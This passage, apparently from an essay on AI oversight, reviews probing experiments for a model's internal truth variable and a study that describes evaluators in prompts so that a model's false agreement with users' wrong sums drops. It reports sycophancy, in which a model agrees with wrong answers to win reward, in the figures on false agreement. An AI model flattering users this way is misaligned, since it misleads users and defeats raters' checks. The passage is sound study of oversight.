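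The variable was hard to find in other tasks. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. A probe that could judge "exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" for a list of two cities scored 0.57 for a list of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore had usable information about the longer lists, but in a form the first probe couldn't detect. In early layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities misclassified almost every negated statement, which suggests it had learned something about wording. Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the direction a probe found.

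Poulis and colleagues tested only small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) and linear probes, so they could have missed a more complicated variable. Still, their probes worked best where the model could recall the answer and worst where it had to keep track of several steps. Checking a calendar program or a plan to protect a diamond is more like tracking several steps, and raters most need help with tasks of that kind.

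### Telling the model about its evaluator

Developers can also try to change what the model learns to associate with the labels, as in the addition experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, where each prompt described the evaluator. They hope the model will attribute mistakes in the labels to the evaluator described, and not repeat them when the prompt describes a different one.

When the user's sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and a reward of s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from one example to the next. If the values of s were spread evenly over that range, both answers earned 1 on average, so the rewards favoured neither answer unless the model had information about s. Training without descriptions therefore left the model's strong tendency to agree almost unchanged, with false agreement at 47.4 per cent before training and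 47.9 per cent after it.

With descriptions, false agreement fell to 21.6 per cent on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. To check whether the extra words alone had caused the improvement, the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, and false agreement was 47.6 per cent. The 21.6 per cent average does not represent a typical run, because in three of the nine runs the model kept its original tendency to agree. The runs differed only in their random starting numbers, so which rule the model learned depended on chance.

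A second test used political articles. The researchers trained a model on articles with four different slants, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for "unbiased" articles, a label that never appeared in training. Another AI judged 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the labels prevented only about half of the drop caused by the slanted articles. The judge was related to the model that wrote the training articles, and the researchers treat the result as a rough indication.

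The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize proposals. Developers would collect labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, tag each label with its evaluator's number in the series, and then ask the model for the answers of an evaluator numbered far beyond the last. The Center objected that the model might learn what process produced the labels with each tag. Given a number that no real process could have produced, it would have nothing sensible to predict, or might treat the number as an accident.

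The addition test went only slightly beyond its training data, which already included fairly strict evaluators. The researchers also knew every correct sum, so they could describe exactly how each evaluator went wrong. A developer working on the calendar program who has never heard of the century rule cannot mention it in her descriptions of reviewers. If she asks for the verdict of a very strict reviewer, the model may give her the verdict of someone who tests two hundred dates instead of twenty, all before 2100.
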